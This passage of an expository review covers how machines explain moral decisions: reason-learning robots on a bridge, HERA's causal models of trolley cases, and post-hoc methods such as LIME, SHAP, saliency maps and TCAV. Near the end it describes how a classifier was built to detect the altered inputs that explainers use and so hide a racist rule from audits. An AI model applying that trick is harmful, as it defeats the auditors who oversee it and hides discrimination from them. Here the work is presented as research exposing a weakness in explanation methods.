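Someone has to write all those principles in advance. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes a robot that learns them from criticism. The robot learns its ordinary job by *reinforcement learning*, trying actions to find which bring the most reward. A separate module holds its moral reasons and blocks any action that conflicts with them.

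Their example is a robot that delivers packages across a river by a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall in, and they drown if nobody helps them. If the robot moves onto a part of the bridge where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. It can move in four directions, wait, or pull someone next to it out of the water.

The module uses a logic of reasons developed by the philosopher John Horty. Each rule links a fact to a kind of action, for example "if someone is drowning, rescue them". A fact *triggers* the rules that mention it. When two triggered rules require incompatible actions, the one with higher priority *defeats* the other. If neither has priority, the robot could follow more than one consistent set of rules, and it picks a set at random.

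The robot starts with no rules. If it drives past a drowning person, a *moral judge*, who may be a human observer, tells it that it should have rescued the person because they were drowning, and the robot adds that rule. If it later knocks someone off the bridge, it learns in the same way to wait when the bridge is occupied.

Then the robot meets both situations at once. Someone is drowning, and someone else is standing on the bridge between the robot and the water's edge. Both rules apply and the robot can't obey both, so it picks one at random and ends up waiting. The judge says it should have gone to the rescue. The robot already has a rule for that, so it only ranks that rule above the one it followed. Next time it will go to the rescue, even if that means pushing the other person into the water.

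The explanations are short at every stage. Before the last correction, an accurate explanation would be that the robot had a reason to wait and a reason to rescue, had no ranking between them, and chose at random. That may alarm people, but the judge can see from it exactly what to correct.

Some people will disagree with the correction, since many think it is worse to push someone into dangerous water than to fail to pull someone out. The robot's record shows which reasons it acted on, not whether they were good. But because the disputed priority is a single line in a short list, critics can see exactly what they disagree with.

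### From the bridge to a prototype

Dargasz (2025) built a working version for her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. She separates moral *constraints*, such as not pushing people into the water, from moral *goals*, such as rescuing them. Blocking actions is enough to enforce a constraint, but a rescue takes a series of actions. Suppose people in the water can't get out but are in no danger of drowning. The robot ought to help them eventually, but there is never a moment when it has definitely failed to, so a filter for unsafe actions would let it put off the rescue forever. Dargasz's design therefore hands control to a neural network trained for rescues when the robot has a duty to rescue someone.

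The prototype learned its reasons from feedback in simulated bridge worlds and acted on them. The feedback came from a program with hand-written rules, not from people. The tests are good evidence that the prototype can learn a consistent set of reasons from a consistent teacher. Human critics would be harder to learn from because they disagree.

Suppose one judge tells the robot to put rescuing first and another later tells it to put waiting first. Each rule then has priority over the other, so each defeats the other. Under the definitions in the 2024 paper, neither rule can bind the robot, even though both judges cared about the victims. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may be inconsistent and leave the problem to future research.

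A correction can also change more than it should. When the robot learns that it followed the wrong rule, it ranks the right one above every rule it was acting on at the time, including any that were unrelated to the mistake. If one of those unrelated rules later conflicts with the right one, the robot will apply a priority that no judge gave it.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to almost any AI system, including language models. Its main example is a therapy assistant. A moral module uses learned reasons to determine which kinds of action are permissible or required, such as assessing the risk that a patient will harm herself. The language model writes the reply, and a third component, the guard, enforces the module's verdict.

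This lets people inspect the moral reasoning, but someone or something still has to decide whether a particular reply counts as assessing the risk. Jahn and colleagues recognise this difficulty, pointing out that there are reasons to respect privacy but no reasons to produce one particular string of words. The module's record can explain why the assistant had to ask about self-harm, but not why the model chose a question that the patient found cold. Two proof-of-concept implementations exist, and a fuller evaluation is still to come.

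### Where the record runs out

These systems have a clear advantage in fidelity, because the reasons in the record are the ones the decision procedure used. But the record begins only once the facts have reached that procedure. In the bridge example, the simulation labels each situation with the morally relevant facts. A real robot would need a camera and probably a trained network to recognise that someone was drowning. If it ignored a drowning swimmer, its record could accurately show that the procedure had been given no facts about anyone drowning, without showing why the robot had failed to recognise the danger. Speith accepts that components such as image recognition may need post-hoc methods to explain them.

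The ward robot's probabilities raise the same problem. Suppose it learned them from records in which staff had rarely marked one group's requests as urgent. It would then tend to reach those patients late and explain that they had most likely wanted water. That explanation would be faithful to every step of its reasoning, but the bias would be hidden in the figure of 0.70. To assess fairness, a reviewer would need to know where that figure came from as well as see the graph.

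The two approaches differ most in how easy they are to understand. Anyone can understand two rules and a priority. The argument graph looks manageable with three possible tasks, but Speith's full version of the ward has 34, because he distinguishes them by urgency, power and time. If three patients each have a request waiting, there are 39,304 (34 × 34 × 34) combinations to consider. Speith expects his method to be slow and calls for shortcuts. One shortcut he describes is a principle that applies as soon as the probability of an emergency passes a fixed threshold. This principle can make the graph unnecessary and is much easier to explain.

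Otherwise somebody has to simplify the graph, and the framework doesn't specify how. The 2019 paper says that it doesn't discuss how to extract useful explanations. Speith suggests storing each principle's rationale in separate wordings for doctors and patients. That would help people understand the individual principles, but not how the robot weighed them against each other. He leaves the rest to future work by computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists.

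The bridge robot avoids this problem by considering less. Its fixed priority gives the same answer whether going to the rescue is certain to knock someone into the water or has only a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Dargasz notes that people's intuitions about the case change with these probabilities, and she discusses ignoring them as a weakness of the approach. The ward robot takes probabilities into account, which is largely why its graph is so hard to read. A designer who wants short explanations may therefore be tempted to build a cruder decision-maker.

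Assessability is good in both cases, at least for people who can see everything that affected the decision. An ethics committee could read the bridge robot's priorities before anyone used it, and object to the one that lets it push people in. For the ward robot, the committee would need not only the ranked principles but also the weights and utilities, which determine whether a duty to save lives still prevails when there is a 1 per cent doubt about the battery.

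This is largely a judgement about designs. Speith concludes that his framework can in principle satisfy all three criteria, and leaves its performance in real systems to future research. Dargasz's experiments tested the robot's behaviour but not how well people understood it. A useful next test would show nurses the short explanation of why the ward robot left, then ask them what the robot would do if the gauge were unreliable. If they answered that it would always try to save the patient, the explanation would have misled them, even though every sentence in it was true.

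## How can the reasons that decided a moral verdict be computed?

The ward robot's argument graph records everything that went into a decision, but somebody still has to pick out the few entries worth mentioning. In a simpler system, a program can make that selection by logic. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) introduced HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), a software library that determines whether an action is morally permissible. A later extension works out which facts the verdict depended on.

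### A model and a principle

HERA needs a description of the situation, called a *causal agency model*, which lists the actions available to the agent, their possible consequences and what the agent would intend by each action. Every action and consequence has a numerical utility, and HERA treats those with positive utility as good, negative utility as bad and zero utility as neutral. An equation for each consequence specifies when it occurs. In the basic version, everything is either true or false, with no probabilities.

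HERA also needs an ethical principle, written as a logical formula. It works out what would happen if the agent took an action, then checks whether the formula is true of the result. If it is, the action is permissible.

The library's utilitarian principle permits an action if no alternative has a higher total utility. The deontological principle permits any action that is not bad in itself, whatever its consequences. The do-no-harm principle forbids any action that causes something bad. The principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, allows harm as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) adds Kant's rule against treating people merely as means.

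Lindner and colleagues leave open which principle is correct. They suggest that more people may accept an action if several principles permit it, and that a robot can hesitate and ask for advice when the principles disagree. In one of their examples, a care robot could get the elderly Mr. Smith to exercise by telling him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if he doesn't. The utilitarian principle permits the lie because the benefit to his health outweighs the harm of the false belief, but the principle of double effect forbids it because the false belief is the means of making him healthy.

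Several of these principles depend on what an action causes. In HERA, an action causes a consequence if both occur and the consequence would not have occurred without the action. To test this, HERA switches the action off in the model, leaves the other actions unchanged, and recalculates the consequences.

### Two people and a lever

The extension that finds reasons comes from Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019). In their main example, a runaway trolley is heading towards person 1. A bystander can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill person 2. The model has two equations:

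- person 1 dies := not *pull*
- person 2 dies := *pull*

Each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1. Pulling the lever and refraining both have 0. The do-no-harm principle says that an action *a* is permissible if and only if, for every consequence *c*,

Bad(*c*) → ¬Causes(*a*, *c*)

In words, if a consequence is bad, the action must not cause it.

Pulling the lever fails this test because person 2 dies and would otherwise have lived. Refraining passes, even though person 1 dies, because the model treats it as a separate action that appears in neither equation. When HERA switches refraining off, the lever still hasn't been pulled, so person 1 still dies and refraining doesn't count as the cause. Lindner and Möllney set the model up this way to distinguish causing harm from letting it happen.

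### Which facts guarantee the verdict?

The simplest way to explain why refraining is permissible would be to recite the whole formula. Even in this tiny case, that means reporting eight statements about what is bad and what causes what. Half of them concern things that don't happen if the bystander refrains, so they can be ignored. The rest amount to two conditions:

1. Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death, or that death isn't bad.
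2. Refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival, or that survival isn't bad.

Both conditions must hold, and either half of a condition is enough to satisfy it. Taking one half from each therefore gives four combinations that guarantee the verdict:

| Half of condition 1 | Half of condition 2 | True in this model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death | Refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival | Yes |
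| Refraining doesn't cause person 1's death | Person 2's survival isn't bad | Yes |
| Person 1's death isn't bad | Refraining doesn't cause person 2's survival | No |
| Person 1's death isn't bad | Person 2's survival isn't bad | No |

(The paper misprints the last two combinations and reverses the inequality that defines "bad". The versions here follow from the two conditions.)

Each combination is minimal, because removing either half would leave one condition unsettled. Lindner and Möllney call such a combination a *sufficient reason*, and HERA's explanations include only those that are true in its model, here the first two. A listener can use a sufficient reason to infer part of the rule behind the verdict. The first row, for example, shows that this robot will approve of any action that causes nothing, however terrible the outcome.

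### Which facts would have reversed it?

A *necessary reason* is a condition whose failure would have reversed the verdict. Both numbered conditions are necessary reasons. The first would fail only if person 1's death were bad and refraining caused it. The death is already bad in the model, so HERA drops that part and reports only that refraining didn't cause it. HERA keeps the second condition in full, that person 2's survival is not both bad and an effect of refraining, which is true but would be a strange thing to tell a bystander.

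HERA can avoid such strange answers by looking for facts that are both necessary and part of a sufficient reason. Lindner and Möllney adapted this idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's analysis of causes. Only one fact qualifies here, so HERA can generate the explanation that refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause person 1's death.

Pulling the lever is impermissible because person 2's death is bad and pulling causes it. Together, these two facts are sufficient for the verdict. Each is also necessary, because the principle would permit pulling if the death weren't bad or if pulling didn't cause it.

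Necessary reasons are more useful to someone who wants a different result, since they show what would have to change. When a verdict has more than one adequate basis, a sufficient reason may not be necessary. Suppose pulling the lever would kill both people. Either death is enough to make pulling impermissible, so each is a sufficient reason, but neither is necessary. HERA then finds no fact that is both necessary and sufficient, and has to use one of the other kinds of reason.

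In such cases a system can mislead people by reporting only some of the true reasons. In the earlier example, April's race and her poor grades were each enough to put her last, so a system that reported one sufficient reason could mention her grades and leave out her race. A necessary reason would have to cover both. Where discrimination is possible, a system should report every sufficient reason that holds, or the necessary ones.

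### Why this plan and not another?

A robot usually carries out a series of actions, and judging them one at a time can give the wrong answer because a later step may repair harm done by an earlier one. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) therefore extended the principles to whole plans. Under its do-no-harm principle, a plan is impermissible if leaving out some of its steps would have avoided a harm that remains at the end. The harm may depend on a combination of steps, so in the worst case a program has to try every combination, and a plan with ten steps has 1,024.

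People who question a plan often have an alternative in mind. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that gives such people contrastive explanations. In its example, a railway conductor uses planning software that follows the do-no-harm principle. A train is about to kill five people, and pulling a lever would divert it to a track where it would kill one. The software recommends leaving the lever alone, and the conductor asks why he shouldn't pull it.

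The system turns the user's question into a constraint and has the planner search for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the do-no-harm principle. No such plan exists, so the system drops the principle and searches again. It then compares the necessary reasons for the verdicts on the two plans, refraining and pulling. Refraining is permissible because it doesn't cause the five deaths, while pulling is impermissible because it causes the one death.

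The conductor can then repeat his question under another principle, such as utilitarianism. The system answers that pulling is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. But it still judges refraining by the do-no-harm principle and calls it permissible. The answer omits that utilitarianism forbids refraining, so he can't use it to compare the two plans by the same standard. Judging both plans under both principles would easily fix this.

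### Predicting the robot's next verdict

Krarup and colleagues also tested whether such explanations teach people anything about the principle behind them. They recruited 300 people online and analysed the answers of 245, after excluding anyone who took less than three minutes or more than thirty. Participants read about the trolley with five people on one track and one on the other. They then saw a robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with a reason based on one of three principles:

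| Principle | Verdict on pulling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Pulling a lever is not inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Saving five lives is better than saving one |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Pulling causes the one person's death |

For each principle, one group saw only this explanation. A second group also saw the verdict on refraining and the reason for it, which made the explanation contrastive. That gave six groups of about 40 people.

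All participants then read the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five people is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. They rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four verdicts: pushing is ethical, refraining is ethical, both are, or neither is. They were instructed to set aside their own moral views.

The explanations changed people's predictions. Those who read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing, and less likely to approve of refraining, than those who read either of the others. The most informative comparison is between the deontological and utilitarian groups that saw only the verdict on pulling, because both read that pulling the lever was permissible and only the reason differed. These two groups still made significantly different predictions about the footbridge, so they must have learned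 something from the reason itself.

Contrastive wording made no significant difference. Krarup and colleagues suggest that people may supply the contrast themselves, or that the shorter explanations already contained enough information. The closest result to a benefit was in the do-no-harm groups, where people who saw the contrastive version were somewhat more confident that the robot would approve of refraining (*p* = 0.065). In the deontological groups, people who saw the contrastive version were, if anything, more inclined to predict that the robot would approve of neither option (*p* = 0.07), which would be a mistake because refraining isn't bad in itself.

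The study has two important limits. First, every group received an explanation, so the study can't show how much an explanation improves people's predictions compared with the verdict alone. Second, the deontological explanation doesn't mention pushing people off bridges. To predict that the robot would forbid it, participants had to assume that the robot considered pushing inherently bad, presumably because they themselves did. If the robot's designers had given pushing a utility of 0, the same explanation would have been just as accurate but would have led those participants to the wrong prediction.

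### How good are the explanations?

HERA does well on fidelity because the formula that produces the verdict also produces the reasons, so the explanation includes everything the principle weighs. If HERA forbids pulling because pulling causes person 2's death, a listener may want to know how much person 1's life counted in favour of pulling. Under the do-no-harm principle, it didn't count at all. By contrast, Jahn and colleagues favour reasons that stronger reasons can override, partly because the reasoning then shows how the system balanced them.

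But these reasons for a verdict may not be the robot's reasons for acting. In the trolley case, the deontological principle permits both pulling the lever and refraining, so "pulling isn't bad in itself" can't explain why a robot pulled it. Similarly, the system for plans can be added to an existing planner, and the user chooses which principle to apply. If the planner didn't take that principle into account, the system's answer is a justification rather than a reason explanation, because it shows whether the plan passes a moral test but not why the planner chose it.

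Lindner and Möllney discuss a related objection based on an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. Someone who visits a friend in hospital shouldn't explain the visit by saying that it does no harm, because the friend wants to hear that the visitor cares about him. A care robot whose explanations cite only permissibility would often sound like a visitor who says the visit does no harm, even if its explanations were accurate.

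The explanations are easy to understand in small cases, and the prediction study suggests that people can use them, but it isn't clear how far this extends to harder principles. A listener who has never heard of the do-no-harm principle may not see why causing a death decides the verdict, and HERA can't detect that she needs the principle explained. Finding the reasons can also be slow. Under the principle of double effect, it took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even for the trolley case with two people. Lindner and Möllney expected better algorithms to help, but the number of possible reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

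### When the model settles the verdict

HERA's explanations help readers assess the principle it applied, but they help much less in assessing its model. Somebody could rewrite the first equation in the trolley case, replacing "person 1 dies := not *pull*" with "person 1 dies := *refrain*". The bystander always does exactly one of pulling and refraining, so both versions predict the same deaths whatever he chooses. But with the new equation, person 1 survives when HERA switches refraining off, so refraining now counts as the cause of a bad consequence and the do-no-harm principle forbids it. Pulling the lever is still impermissible, so the bystander has no permissible option.

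Philosophers have argued for decades about whether letting someone die is morally different from killing. In HERA, the modeller settles the question by choosing between two equations. The claim that refraining "doesn't cause" the death is then presented in the explanation as a fact about the trolley case, although it follows from the modeller's choice.

Designers can also change the principle instead of the model. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel define a stricter version, based on Asimov's first law, that also forbids a robot to allow harm that it could have prevented. This version permits nothing in either the lever case or the footbridge case. The disagreement is at least visible here, because anyone can see which principle the robot follows.

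The utilities matter just as much. The same paper assigns a utility of 0 to pulling a lever and −1 to pushing a man, and those two numbers alone determine what its deontological principle permits. Lindner and Möllney point out that many textbooks say deontology forbids pulling the lever too, and that a modeller could reproduce this verdict by giving pulling a negative utility. An explanation of that verdict would only restate the number in words. In an example from *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020), a robot can either lie to an old man or beg him to exercise. The system's explanation is that lying is impermissible because it is bad and begging is permissible because it isn't, which doesn't help anyone who doubts that lying is bad.

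Two models of the same situation can produce the same verdict for different reasons. If the modeller assigns a negative utility to the lie Mr. Smith's robot tells, the principle of double effect forbids the lie because the act itself is bad. If the modeller assigns the negative utility to the resulting false belief instead, the principle forbids the lie because it uses something bad as a means. Each explanation is faithful to its model, and nothing about Mr. Smith's situation determines which one he should hear.

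The test for causes can produce stranger results. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel describe an overloaded boat that will sink with everyone aboard unless the crew throw the biggest person into the sea. He will die either way, so by HERA's definition throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death, and the principle of double effect permits it. An accurate explanation of that verdict would have to include the claim that the crew didn't cause his death. Krarup and colleagues use a simpler definition for plans, under which a plan causes any final outcome that one of its actions produced, so the crew would have caused his death.

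### The house that wouldn't evacuate

Such problems also arise outside philosophers' examples. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe one that arose in Juno, a new implementation of HERA, when they modelled a smart home on fire at night. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to leave. Getting people to safety had a utility of 10, and having the lights on had a utility of −1 because it used electricity. Under the principle of double effect, the home would not evacuate people.

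People needed the lights to see their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety. Having the lights on also counted as slightly bad because it used electricity, and the principle forbids using anything bad as a means, however small the harm. The developers had written the model themselves but hadn't noticed this problem. They couldn't agree on a solution, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The electricity use would still count as equally bad, but it would no longer be a means to safety, so this objection to the evacuation would disappear.

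An explanation would have been very useful here. If the home had reported that it couldn't evacuate anyone because having the lights on was bad and was a means to safety, any resident would have known from the absurd verdict that something was wrong with the model. But in the trolley case, many people find it natural to say that refraining doesn't cause the death, so they are unlikely to ask which equation produced that answer.

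*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) also raises the concern that a person has to build HERA's causal models in advance, and the agent can't revise them when circumstances change. The original HERA paper acknowledges that models must be built by hand and offers a partial remedy for uncertainty about what is good. A robot can hold several models at once and adjust its confidence in each as it sees people praise or condemn things. In the paper's example, a robot is initially unsure whether killing three people or baking them a cake is good. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, its confidence that utilitarianism permits the killing falls from 50% to 20%. But this method treats praise as evidence of what is good, and it leaves the causal equations as the modeller wrote them.

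Dennis and Fisher conclude that asking the people affected to approve a model isn't enough, because those people could easily miss what the developers missed. They also recommend testing the system on situations where the right answer is clear, and they tried to verify that the home would evacuate in every fire, by day or by night. Nobody can check the trolley verdict this way, because people disagree about the right answer. A reviewer could still run the case with both versions of the equation and report that the verdict on refraining depends on which version the modeller chose.

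## How well do methods that explain a trained network from outside do?

HERA can compute the reasons for a verdict because its principle is written as a formula. A network that learned moral judgement from examples, as Delphi did, has no such formula, so explaining its verdicts requires a post-hoc method. The best-known methods belong to four families. Some change an input and check whether the output changes. Others fit a simple model that imitates the network, highlight the parts of an input that influenced the output, or test whether the network responds to a concept that people already use.

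An invented example helps to compare them. A moral classifier reads the sentence "He took her bike without asking" and gives it a score for "wrong" between 0 and 1. A tester then blanks out one or both of the key phrases and runs the classifier again:

| Phrases left in the sentence | Score for "wrong" |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Only "took her bike" | 0.30 |
| Only "without asking" | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

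### Changing an input

The tester has already used the simplest method, which Speith calls *change impact analysis*, a term from software development. Removing "without asking" lowers the score by 0.60, and removing "took her bike" lowers it by 0.50, so both phrases mattered. The two drops add up to 1.10, which is more than the whole score and suggests that each phrase's effect depends on the other.

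Results like these are easy to understand because people often explain their own choices this way. Speith still doubts their fidelity because, as with Kant's merchant, different reasons can lead to the same behaviour. A well-chosen change can rule out some of those reasons, but it is hard to know what to change.

There may also be far too many changes to try. A sentence of twenty words has more than a million possible combinations of blanks.

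### Fitting a simple model: LIME and SHAP

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") deals with this by sampling. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier without looking inside. It divides the input into parts that people recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of a picture. It hides random selections of these parts and runs the classifier on each altered copy. Finally, it fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The explanation of an input *x* is

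*ξ*(*x*) = argmin [*L*(*f*, *g*, *πₓ*) + Ω(*g*)], over all *g* in *G*

Here *f* is the classifier, *G* is the set of simple models allowed, and "argmin" picks the model *g* with the lowest total. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*. Ω(*g*) measures how complicated *g* is, for instance by counting the words it uses. For linear models, Ribeiro and colleagues use the loss

*L* = Σ *πₓ*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

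where *z* is an altered copy and *z*′ records which parts are still in it. The weight *πₓ*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²) shrinks as the distance *D* between the copy and the original grows, and *σ* sets how quickly it shrinks.

The bike sentence has only four copies. If they all get equal weight, the best linear fit starts at 0.10, adds 0.30 for "took her bike" and 0.40 for "without asking". The fit gives the full sentence 0.80 instead of the classifier's 0.90, and it is also off by 0.10 on each of the other three copies.

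The linear model misses because it has to give each phrase the same effect whether or not the other is present. Neither phrase raises the classifier's score much alone. "Took her bike" raises it from 0.20 to 0.30 and "without asking" raises it to 0.40, but together they raise it to 0.90. Borrowing a bike is usually fine, and so are most things people do without asking. Only the combination is wrong, and a linear model can't represent that. By a standard measure, the fit still accounts for 86 per cent of the variation in the scores, so a developer could easily accept it without noticing that it leaves out the moral point.

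Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested estimating how well the simple model fits and showing users the result. Their formula also allows other kinds of simple model, and a decision tree with four leaves would reproduce the bike scores exactly. The choice of parts also limits what the method can explain. They gave the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches can't explain that label, because the tone is everywhere. A moral classifier that responded to sarcasm might be hard to explain for the same reason.

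LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME's explanation of how the program classified one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with Christianity or atheism. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. Someone who saw only the accuracy figure would have trusted the program.

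SHAP ("Shapley additive explanations") is a similar method that takes its weights from game theory. An input's SHAP value is its average contribution to the score over every order in which the inputs can be added. "Took her bike" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.30. "Without asking" adds 0.20 or 0.60, so its value is 0.40. The values sum to 0.70, which equals the difference between the scores of the full sentence and the blanked one.

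Another classifier might give 0.50 to "took her bike" alone and 0.60 to "without asking" alone, but give the same scores as the first when both phrases are present or both are missing. It treats the phrases as two separate offences. Its SHAP values are also 0.30 and 0.40, and so are its LIME effects if the copies have equal weight. Someone who saw only these numbers couldn't tell which of the two moral views the classifier had learned.

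### Highlighting what influenced the output

A *saliency map* is a copy of the input, usually a picture, with the influential parts highlighted. Most versions use the *gradient*, which measures how much the network's output score would change if a pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains networks, already calculates gradients, so obtaining them takes little extra computation. Displaying them directly is called *vanilla backpropagation*, and it tends to produce a scatter of dots that even experts find hard to read.

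Researchers have tried several ways to improve these maps. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative signals, which count against the predicted label. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and *SmoothGrad* averages the maps from many slightly noisy copies of the image. *Grad-CAM* uses larger features from the last convolutional layer, a late stage of an image network, instead of single pixels. It produces a soft heatmap that can be laid over the photograph.

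Saliency maps can also colour the words of a text. A map of the bike sentence might shade "without asking" slightly darker than "took her bike", which would give a reader about as much information as the two LIME effects.

### Testing for a human concept

TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") lets the user choose which concept to test. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced it mainly for images, but the steps are the same for a network that reads text.

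Suppose developers want to know whether a lack of permission influences the moral classifier. They collect descriptions of people acting without permission and a random set of other descriptions. They run the network on both sets and record the activity in one of its layers, then train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of recordings. The *concept activation vector*, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the recordings for people acting without permission.

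Next they take each description *x* that belongs to the class "wrong" and calculate

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

Here *a*(*x*) is the layer's activity, and *h* turns that activity into the score for "wrong". *S*(*x*) measures how fast that score rises as the activity moves in the direction of the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of descriptions for which *S*(*x*) is positive, so 160 out of 200 gives 0.80. It ignores the size of *S*(*x*), so a concept that raised the score for "wrong" only slightly in every description would still get a TCAV score of 1.

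A set of random examples also yields a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole process, typically 500 times, with different random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" tested TCAV on four networks trained on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. The researchers varied how often the captions were wrong, then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to find out whether it relied on the picture or the caption. The TCAV scores closely matched the results. When fifty online workers tried to judge the same thing from saliency maps, they were right only 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

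### Speith's ratings

In 2023 Speith rated nine methods on his three criteria. The ratings are his own judgements, not measurements, and he describes his points as mostly theoretical. A plus is good, a minus is bad, and a question mark means he found no data.

| Method | Comprehensibility | Fidelity | Assessability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | + | − | + |
| LIME | + | −− | + |
| Vanilla backpropagation | −− | + | − |
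| Guided backpropagation | − | − | − |
| Integrated gradients | − | ? | − |
| SmoothGrad | + | ? | − |
| Grad-CAM | + | + | − |
| TCAV | + | + | ++ |
| Feature visualisation | − | + | −− |

(Feature visualisation adjusts random noise until it strongly activates chosen neurons. The resulting picture may show what those neurons respond to, but only by luck does it bear on anything that a stakeholder wants to know.)

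Speith gives LIME the worst mark for fidelity because it ignores the inside of the network. He also cites Amparore and colleagues, who found that many implementations of LIME gave unstable and unfaithful explanations. He rates LIME well for assessability because people in experiments used it to spot wrong classifications and improve a classifier.

Grad-CAM scores lower on assessability because, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues, its heatmap for a network's best guess, such as "wolf", often looks much like its heatmap for an unlikely one, such as "flute". A sensible-looking heatmap is therefore weak evidence that the guess was sensible.

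TCAV does best overall. Its users can ask directly about a concept such as gender instead of searching a map for signs of it, but they need to know enough about networks to choose a layer. However, he never mentions TCAV when discussing fidelity, so the plus he gives it there has no stated support.

### Does the map depend on the network?

The pluses for vanilla backpropagation and Grad-CAM rest on a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. Randomising the weights erases what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't have been showing what the trained network relied on. In another test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

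Vanilla backpropagation and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any network or training. People had found these maps convincing because they showed the object's outline.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two methods that Speith marked with a question mark. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially when the researchers shuffled the labels. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of the network, although the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. A person looking at the picture might miss that change, though it would show up in a statistical comparison.

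Passing the test can't show that a method gives faithful information, though Speith treats it as a sign that it does. A map could change with every network and be wrong about all of them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that vanilla and guided backpropagation both passed a modified version that used pictures with more than one object, so there is much less reason to rate one above the other on fidelity. Researchers still use the original test, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) on a new kind of image model, and it remains a quick way to reject a bad method.

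*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the US Food and Drug Administration, found a different weakness in heatmaps. The researchers applied two relatives of Grad-CAM to a network that looks for lesions in synthetic mammograms. When they lowered the simulated radiation dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps shifted noticeably while the network's accuracy stayed stable. They conclude that evaluations of such methods should check consistency first. The network may have used different parts of the image each time and still got the right answer, in which case the heatmaps were accurate, but a doctor looking at them would have no way to tell.

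### Hiding a racist rule from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP explain a classifier's decisions by running it on altered inputs, which often look artificial. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest company could exploit this. Using records of 6,172 defendants from Florida, they wrote a classifier that labelled every African-American defendant, and nobody else, high-risk. They then trained a detector to recognise altered inputs, so that the classifier applied the racist rule to inputs that looked real and used a harmless made-up feature to decide the rest.

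On real defendants held back for testing, the version built to fool LIME always agreed with the racist rule, yet LIME ranked the made-up feature as the most important for every defendant. In one example, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still ranked the made-up feature first in 84 per cent of cases. The version built to fool SHAP agreed with the racist rule less often, 91 per cent of the time.

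The attack requires deliberate fraud, and it hides the bias only from methods that query the classifier with artificial inputs. An auditor who compared the labels of real Black and white defendants would see the bias. But classifiers that weren't built to deceive have the same underlying weakness. Nobody would write "He … without asking", so a classifier's score for it may have little to do with how it handles ordinary English. Researchers were still working on the problem six years later, when *SHLIME* (2025) offered a defence against the attack.

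### Different models, same explanation

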